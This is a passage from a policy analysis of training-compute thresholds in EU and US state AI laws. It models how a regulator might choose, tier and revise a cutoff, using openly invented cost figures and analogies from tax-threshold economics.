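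CSIS finds that the laws impose similar duties but differ in scope, which seems to count against the view that differences in duties matter more than the cutoff. But its categories are broad, so two laws that both require incident reports can still differ on whether the theft of a model is an incident. Much of the difference in scope also concerns risks and harms, so a common compute cutoff would not remove it.

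Michigan's bill has no compute cutoff, but it could still cover Alder. It would apply to a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. At Heim and Koessler's prices, adjusted for 2026, Alder's training run cost about $28 million, so the bill would cover Alder if its other runs brought the total above $100 million. The bill would not cover Cedar, whose run cost about $1.4 million.

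### Why companies withheld products from Europe

Several companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU for reasons that had little to do with compute. Critics of European regulation often cite these cases.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Google left the EU out of a wide release in May 2023 and launched there in July | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy |
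| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | A dispute over training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced a delay in June 2024 and brought the features to European iPhones in April 2025 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that can read images | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them | Meta called European regulation unpredictable, and press reports pointed to data protection law |

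Meta's decisions in 2024 allow a rough test of whether the cutoff was responsible. In July it released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, a text model that had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In September it released two Llama 3.2 models that could read images, under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The larger one was built on a text model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

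6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The image training added to this, but probably not enough to reach 10^25. Meta therefore released a model above the European threshold and withheld models that were probably below it. If the threshold had driven these decisions, one would expect Meta to have withheld the model above it and released the others.

Meta made these decisions before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, which weakens the test. The cases from 2023 and 2024 are good evidence that privacy and competition law can keep products out of Europe, but much weaker evidence of how companies will treat the compute cutoff now that it is enforceable.

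Some restrictions came from the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model, because it was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS reports that in June the US government ordered the company to block people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and another model, Fable. Europeans would have lost access under that order even if the EU had no AI Act.

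Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025). METR explain that a developer that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it complies with the law in some other way. Meta objected to the content of the Code, and a cutoff of 10^26 would not have resolved that objection for any model above the cutoff.

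### One document for several laws

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to the overlapping laws by combining their paperwork. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and the public summary required by the European Code. It covers any model that falls under either law, so the lower European cutoff largely determines its scope.

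OpenAI's framework includes harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code covers and SB 53 does not. It also uses California's measure of a catastrophe as part of its definition of severe harm. The company evidently found it easier to combine the two lists of risks than to write two frameworks. Anthropic likewise says its compliance framework will serve for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements".

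This is good evidence that large developers can handle two cutoffs without much trouble. It is weaker evidence that the laws changed how these developers work, since both companies had voluntary safety policies years earlier. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. For a company like that, crossing a cutoff changes what it must publish and whether a regulator can hold it to its promises, perhaps more than it changes its testing. A developer without such a policy would have to create one from scratch.

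According to CSIS, the documents fit together so easily because many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups helped draft the European Code and the American bills, and much of what they wrote down was already industry practice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the Code. CSIS therefore thinks the rules developed together, and doubts that the EU exported its approach to the United States.

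### Patchwork or common standard

American states have also copied one another directly. Governor Hochul negotiated New York's switch to California's revenue cutoff to create what the law firm Jones Walker quotes as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws still differ in scope, since New York exempts academic research and California does not. CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 became the settled template once it passed, because it was less controversial than the alternatives.

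Lawyers still disagree about whether the result is one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), say the Illinois law adds to a patchwork. Pozza, Scott and White considered New York's 72-hour deadline enough to create "another unique state standard", even though the state had adopted California's main definitions.

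Differences between state laws do cost developers money. A large developer has to report incidents to a different office in each state. It must renew its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of each state's administrative costs. These three states already have the same compute and revenue cutoffs, but developers still face separate filings, deadlines and fees. There is little reason to think that a common number for the EU and the United States would remove them.

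A developer that has counted its operations can compare the total with two compute cutoffs as easily as with one, so the difference between the cutoffs itself adds little work. The European rules on what to count add more, mostly for developers near a cutoff. For a developer above both cutoffs, such as Birch, the differences in duties matter more than the difference in cutoffs.

The number matters more for Alder, because it decides whether the state duties apply. If they don't, the 72-hour deadline makes no difference to Alder. The number also matters to the public, because a company as large as Alder could sell a very capable model in California without publishing the reports that SB 53 requires of Birch, a much smaller company.

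Avoidance is plausible mainly for developers that are near a cutoff and can do without one of the markets. There is little sign that large companies choose where to sell based on compute cutoffs, and several have asked for a single American standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress turn the state laws into federal law and then override the states, a plan OpenAI called "reverse federalism". That would remove the duplicate filings, but if Congress kept the states' cutoff of 10^26, Alder would remain outside the American rules.

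A government can also accept compliance with another government's law. California, New York and Illinois each allow officials to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, although Illinois requires those rules to include comparable audits. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from some liability if they published certain safety documents or agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements instead. This approach reduces duplicate work without requiring the two governments to agree on a numeric trigger.

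If Congress adopted a different number, the states might follow without being forced to. The California Legislature's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to align its advice on the definitions with federal law, as far as this fits the act's purposes. If the federal cutoff were 10^25, the department would probably recommend the same figure, and New York and Illinois have followed California before.

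## How to choose and revise a cutoff under uncertainty

If Congress writes its own compute threshold into law, or the European Commission revises the existing one, officials will have to pick a value without knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous. The best cutoff depends on the cost of regulating one more model, the harm that regulation would prevent if the model is dangerous, and the chance that a model of a given size is dangerous. Officials can still make rough guesses at all three and publish them.

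### The break-even point

Suppose that covering a model costs C dollars, counting both the developer's compliance work and officials' time. If the model is dangerous, covering it avoids an expected loss of L dollars. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a regulator should cover it when

p × L > C

or, put differently, when p is greater than C/L. L is much smaller than the damage a dangerous model could do, because most such models would never cause a disaster and rules would prevent only some of the disasters. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and the rules would prevent one such disaster in ten, L is $10 million. If C is $1 million, the regulator should cover any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous.

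To turn this into a compute cutoff, the regulator has to assume something about how p rises with compute. An S-shaped curve is a simple choice. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so that 10^25 operations means x = 25:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here m is the point where the chance of danger reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply it rises. Take m = 26 and k = 2. These values are invented, like the dollar figures, and nobody has measured the real ones. They put the chance of danger at about 2% for a model with 10^24 operations, 12% at 10^25 and 50% at 10^26. Setting p equal to C/L and solving for x gives the best cutoff:

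x = m + (1/k) × ln[(C/L) / (1 − C/L)]

With C/L = 0.1, the best cutoff is 26 + 0.5 × ln(0.111), or about 24.9, which means 8 × 10^24 operations. If covering a dangerous model avoided $100 million in harm instead of $10 million, C/L would be 0.01 and the best cutoff would be about 23.7, or 5 × 10^23 operations. A tenfold increase in the harm avoided therefore lowers the cutoff by a factor of about 16, more than the gap between the European and American numbers. Two people who agree about which models are dangerous could still disagree about whether to set the cutoff at 10^25 or 10^26, because they expect the duties to prevent different amounts of harm.

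The stakes matter less if danger sets in more abruptly. With k = 4, the same tenfold change would move the cutoff only fourfold. An error in m always moves the cutoff by the same factor, so a regulator that estimates m ten times too high will also set the cutoff ten times too high.

A regulator that is unsure about m should average the chance of danger over the plausible values instead of relying on its middle guess. Suppose it thinks 25, 26 and 27 are equally likely. A model with 8 × 10^24 operations then has a 10% chance of danger if m is 26, about 45% if m is 25, and 1% if m is 27. The average is nearly 19%, well above the break-even point. It falls to 10% at a cutoff of about 2.8 × 10^24. In this example, uncertainty about where danger begins is a reason to set a lower cutoff, because the chance of danger rises much more if m is 25 than it falls if m is 27.

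### How tax economists solved a similar problem

Governments face the same choice with value-added tax, which most collect only from businesses with sales above a threshold. *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax* (Keen and Mintz, 2004) derives a rule for the best threshold when firms do not change their size in response.

Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, derives the simplest version for parcels entering New Zealand. Suppose it costs customs officers $6 to collect the tax on a parcel and the tax rate is 15%. If the government raises the threshold slightly, it saves $6 on every parcel at the threshold and loses 15% of that parcel's value. The saving and the loss are equal at a threshold of $6 ÷ 0.15 = $40. The number of parcels at the threshold doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies both the saving and the loss.

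The full rule also counts the taxpayer's own compliance cost, and it values a dollar of public revenue at more than a dollar in private hands. Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, restate it for a tax on a firm's whole income:

Z = (δN + K) / ((δ − 1) × T)

Z is the threshold, N the government's cost per taxpayer, K the taxpayer's cost, T the tax rate and δ the value of a dollar of revenue. With invented costs of $100 for the government and $500 for the taxpayer, a 15% rate and a δ of 1.2, the best threshold is about $20,700. With a δ of 1.1, it is about $40,700. Accounting can't determine which δ is right, which is why Creedy stresses that there is no value-free optimum. L in the AI rule also requires a value judgment, because it depends on how much weight officials give to a small chance of a very large disaster.

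The AI rule and the tax rule both set the cutoff where the benefit of covering one more case equals the cost of covering it, and the number of cases near the cutoff cancels out of the calculation. But a tax office knows how much tax it gives up by exempting a firm at the cutoff, while an AI regulator has to guess at p × L.

Governments have not followed the formula even when they had better information. Satterthwaite recounts in *On the Threshold* that Keen and Mintz also simulated a more complicated version with Canadian data. With a 15% tax, the best threshold was $101,500 in yearly sales. Canada's actual threshold was $30,000 and had not changed since 1991. If a tax office with decades of accounts can be off by a factor of three, an error of a factor of ten in AI law is not so surprising.

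That more complicated version lets firms shrink to escape the tax. Kanbur and Keen show that the best threshold could then be higher or lower than the simple rule gives, depending on how many firms there are of each size. If firms can also hide part of their income, the best threshold rises. This second result doesn't carry over well to AI, because a tax office that raises its threshold loses a little revenue from each firm it exempts, whereas an AI regulator that does so may exempt a model that causes a disaster.

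### Why rounding is usually cheap

The invented example gives a best cutoff of 8 × 10^24 operations, which a legislator would probably round to 10^25. If each tenfold range of compute contains 50 models, rounding up leaves out about five, each with a 10% to 12% chance of being dangerous. Covering one of them would cost $1 million and avoid an expected loss of $1 million to $1.2 million. Leaving out all five therefore forgoes only about $500,000 in expected net benefit.

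For small errors there is a general formula:

loss ≈ ½ × n × L × s × d²

where n is the number of models per tenfold range, s is the slope of the danger curve at the best cutoff and d is the error in orders of magnitude. The square appears because a bigger error puts more models on the wrong side of the line and also makes the average mistake worse. In the example s is 0.18, so the loss is about $45 million × d². Larger errors need the full curve, which gives these results:

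| Cutoff | Models on the wrong side | Loss compared with the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 45 covered needlessly | $23 million |
| 5 × 10^24 | 10 covered needlessly | $1.7 million |
| 8 × 10^24 | None | None |
| 10^25 | 5 missed | $0.5 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | 20 missed | $9 million |
| 10^26 | 55 missed | $92 million |

On these numbers, it is reasonable to argue about whether the cutoff should be 10^25 or 10^26, but not about whether it should be 8 × 10^24 or 10^25. A cutoff ten times too high costs about $74 million, while one ten times too low costs about $27 million. The costs differ because the chance of danger rises quickly above the best cutoff and can't fall below zero beneath it.

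Rounding the threshold costs more when many models are close to it. If there were 60 models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 instead of five, rounding would cost $5.6 million. According to Satterthwaite, Keen and Mintz noticed that a tax may have two good thresholds, one very low and one very high, because few firms are close enough to either to change their size in response. An AI regulator could likewise look for a gap in the distribution of models and set a round-number threshold there.

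Missing a dangerous model also costs more if developers adjust to the cutoff. Suppose a developer uses distillation to build a model with an official count just under 10^25 operations but the abilities of one trained on 5 × 10^25. Its chance of being dangerous is 35%, not 12%, so missing it costs $2.5 million instead of less than $0.2 million. The formula assumes that models just below the cutoff are about as dangerous as their compute suggests, and that assumption is less reliable when developers deliberately keep models there.

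The argument for rounding fails if the original cutoff was wrong. Suppose the regulator picks 8 × 10^24 because it believes L is $10 million, but L is actually $100 million. Rounding up to 10^25 still leaves out the same five models, but each omission now costs nearly $10 million, for a total of $49 million. A regulator should therefore spend most of its effort estimating the stakes and the danger curve, and very little choosing exact digits.

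### How fast a fixed number ages

A cutoff that was right when legislators chose it becomes too high as developers learn to do more with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years

or about 15 months. In the example, this means that m falls from 26 to 25 in 15 months and the best cutoff falls with it, from 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^23. A cutoff left at 10^25 would then cost $92 million, exactly as much as choosing 10^26 at the start. Legislators who spend 15 months debating the tenfold gap may lose as much through the delay as they could gain by settling on the right side of it.

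The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then estimated how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. Only three model families had suitable data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The best models of each year also improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what growth in compute explained. Achieving that extra gain through compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year.

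The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used. The first two give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, plausible yearly gains range from none to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was a ninefold yearly gain, with a range of threefold to 40-fold.

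Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress. They trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, together they reduced it by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year.

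| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 15 months |
| Lowest in their range | None | Never |
| Highest in their range | 50 times | 7 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 9 times | 13 months |
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 44 months |

Patel and Han's figure is probably too low for the models that lawmakers worry about. Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European cutoff. Ho and colleagues think efficiency may improve faster at larger scales, though they lack the data to test this. Patel and Han's experiment also left out secret methods and everything developers do after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later improvements can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to 20, so a developer might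 close the tenfold gap with them alone.

The pace may not be steady either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's combined index of AI tests grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. Part of that growth comes from larger training runs, so it doesn't measure efficiency alone.

Fifteen months is a reasonable working figure, but a range of one to three years is fairer. Extrapolating the figure for long would be a mistake. Lowering the European cutoff of 10^25 sixfold a year would bring it to 5 × 10^22 after three years, which is below the Commission's line for calling a model general-purpose. Lowering it threefold a year would bring it to about 4 × 10^23. A regulator can be confident that a fixed cutoff gets weaker over time and still not know how much to lower it.

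There are also reasons to raise a cutoff. Besides the growing burden on smaller developers, Heim and Koessler point out that models of a given size may prove less risky than people feared, and that society may get better at coping with attacks. In the example, these changes would reduce L or raise C. But to offset one year's gains in efficiency and keep the best cutoff where it is, L would have to fall from $10 million to about $2.9 million. That could happen with hacking, if defenders used the new models to fix their software first. It seems less likely with biological weapons, because defences such as vaccines take longer to build.

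### Reviews and the power to amend

A scheduled review, such as the annual one in California's law, makes somebody look at the number regularly, but the cutoff can still become outdated between reviews. If a regulator sets the best possible cutoff each January and efficiency improves sixfold over the year, the cutoff is about six times the best value by December. In the example, the loss would by then be $41 million. The regulator can do better at no cost by choosing the cutoff that will be best at midyear. It is then a little too low in January and a little too high in December, and the loss at either end is no more than about $8 million.

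A review can also change a limit without changing what it exempts. New Zealand did not collect tax on a parcel if the amount due was below $50, which at a rate of 12.5% exempted parcels worth less than $400. When the rate rose to 15% in 2010, the government raised the limit to $60, which kept the threshold at $400. Creedy notes that the simple rule implied a lower threshold, since each parcel now brought in more tax for the same work.

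A delegated power to amend, such as the Commission's under Article 51, lets officials change the cutoff without a new law. But they can leave the power unused, and developers who plan training runs a year ahead will complain about sudden changes. A law could instead lower the cutoff automatically each year unless the regulator objects. The cutoff would then fall even if officials did nothing, but legislators would have to write a rate of progress into the law, and published estimates of that rate range from zero to fiftyfold.

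A regulator could also tie revisions to events. According to Kaplan, Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits would have each laboratory commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. An advantage is that the limit would move when safety work succeeds rather than on a set date. Somebody would still have to judge whether a laboratory had reached the milestone, and in a voluntary scheme that would presumably be the laboratory itself.

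### Cutoffs that follow the largest model

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A fixed cutoff would instead cover more new models each year. A stable number of new models is useful for an office with a fixed staff.

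But the rule can end a company's duties for a model that has not become any safer. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations, so the cutoff is 5 × 10^25, and a company has a covered model at 10^26. If a rival then trains a model with 1.5 × 10^27 operations, the cutoff rises to 1.5 × 10^26 and the company's duties end. Developers also can't know in advance where the cutoff will be, and the largest run may be secret. A regulator could address this by announcing the cutoff once a year, based on the largest run reported to it.

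The bigger problem is that a cutoff tied to the largest training runs moves the wrong way for some dangers. If those runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, a model exactly at the cutoff has the equivalent of 24 times as much compute as one at the cutoff a year earlier. Raising the cutoff makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everybody else, as it may in hacking, where defenders can use the best models too. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous when better models exist, so a regulator worried about both dangers would also need a fixed cutoff below the moving one.

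### Tiers, exits and designation

Heim and Koessler advise attaching stricter duties to a higher cutoff. This follows from the break-even rule if stricter duties cost more per dollar of harm prevented. The table uses the same danger curve as before, with invented costs for three separate duties.

| Duty | Extra cost per model | Extra loss avoided if the model is dangerous | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
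| Notify the regulator | $50,000 | $5 million | 5 × 10^23 |
| Test the model | $1 million | $10 million | 8 × 10^24 |
| Guard it against theft by a foreign state | $5 million | $10 million | 10^26 |

A single cutoff for all three would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Tiers also split one large notch into several smaller ones, so developers have less reason to stop just short of any of them. But tiers give lawyers more lines to argue over, and their cutoffs interact. Kanbur and Keen find that when firms face two thresholds, the best level for one depends on the other.

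A duty's tier should depend only on the ratio of its cost to its benefit, so a heavy duty doesn't always belong at the top. If guarding a model cost $5 million but avoided a loss of $500 million, that duty would belong at 5 × 10^23 with the notification.

A rebuttable presumption lets the developer of a harmless model show that the duties shouldn't apply to it. That reduces the losses from covering too many models, which justifies a lower cutoff. Letting officials designate dangerous models below the cutoff justifies a higher one, because it reduces the losses from covering too few. The next table adds each feature to the original example, in which the duties cost $1 million and avoid $10 million in harm.

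| Feature added to the rule | Best cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10^24 |
| Harmless models get out for $200,000 each | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Officials find and designate half of the dangerous models below the line | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Officials find and designate a tenth of them | 9 × 10^24 |

Letting developers apply for an exemption has a large effect here because most models near the cutoff are harmless. The calculation assumes that officials decide quickly and never exempt a dangerous model by mistake. In Europe, developers must comply while they wait for a decision, so the real saving is smaller.

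How much a power to designate models below the cutoff changes the best cutoff depends almost entirely on how many of the dangerous ones officials would find. If they find only a tenth, the power hardly changes it, and experience with American merger control suggests that officials stop looking once firms stop reporting. A light duty to notify officials of models below the cutoff would help them more than a broad legal power. By this reasoning, California and New York should have a lower cutoff than the EU, other things being equal, because they lack an explicit power to designate, but theirs is ten times higher.

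### Testing what the models can do

Capability tests measure the danger more directly than compute does. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test for biological weapons in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The test compares the two groups' success rates. Developers decide in advance which model abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards.

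A regulator using such a test still has to choose a number. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 18% with it, somebody has to decide whether an increase of eight percentage points is too much. Choosing a number is harder with general capability scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units, so one extra point does not always mean the same improvement. A cutoff can still work, because it only requires ranking models correctly. But a regulator revising a cutoff could not assume that raising it by five points was as big a step as the last five-point increase.

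Even the ranking of models depends on which skill is tested. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on an image-based test. A model could similarly rank low overall but high in biology, so a regulator would need a separate test and cutoff for each danger.

Tests also go out of date. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were also getting harder to measure. The Center for Data Innovation nevertheless wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. That definition would cover efficient models such as the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But developers would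 not know before training whether the law covered them, and that complaint led Senator Wiener to drop the capability clause from SB 1047.

Tests are more useful for checking a compute cutoff than for replacing it. A regulator can test a sample of models just below the cutoff and see how many are dangerous, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the break-even chance is 10%, the regulator would have to test 29 models and find none dangerous to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. For a break-even chance of 1%, it would need 299, more than exist near any of these cutoffs. In a small sample, finding one dangerous model is much stronger evidence than finding a dozen harmless ones.

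### A procedure for a regulator

1. Decide which duties the cutoff will trigger, and estimate what each one costs per model, including officials' time.
2. Write down low, middle and high guesses for the harm each duty would prevent, and for the chance that a model is dangerous at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Work out the break-even cutoff for each combination and publish the guesses with the results.
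3. Ask developers in confidence which of their existing and planned models fall inside that range. If there are few, pick a round number towards the lower end and move on.
4. If there are many, separate the duties, with a cheap notification at the bottom of the range and the expensive work higher up.
5. Give developers of harmless models a quick way out, and give officials the power to designate models below the line and the money to test a sample of them.
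6. Choose the number that should be right halfway to the next review, and hold that review within a year, or at once if a dangerous model turns up below the line.
7. At each review, replace guesses with test results where there are any. Leave the number alone if the new best value is within a factor of two of it, and change it if the difference is larger.
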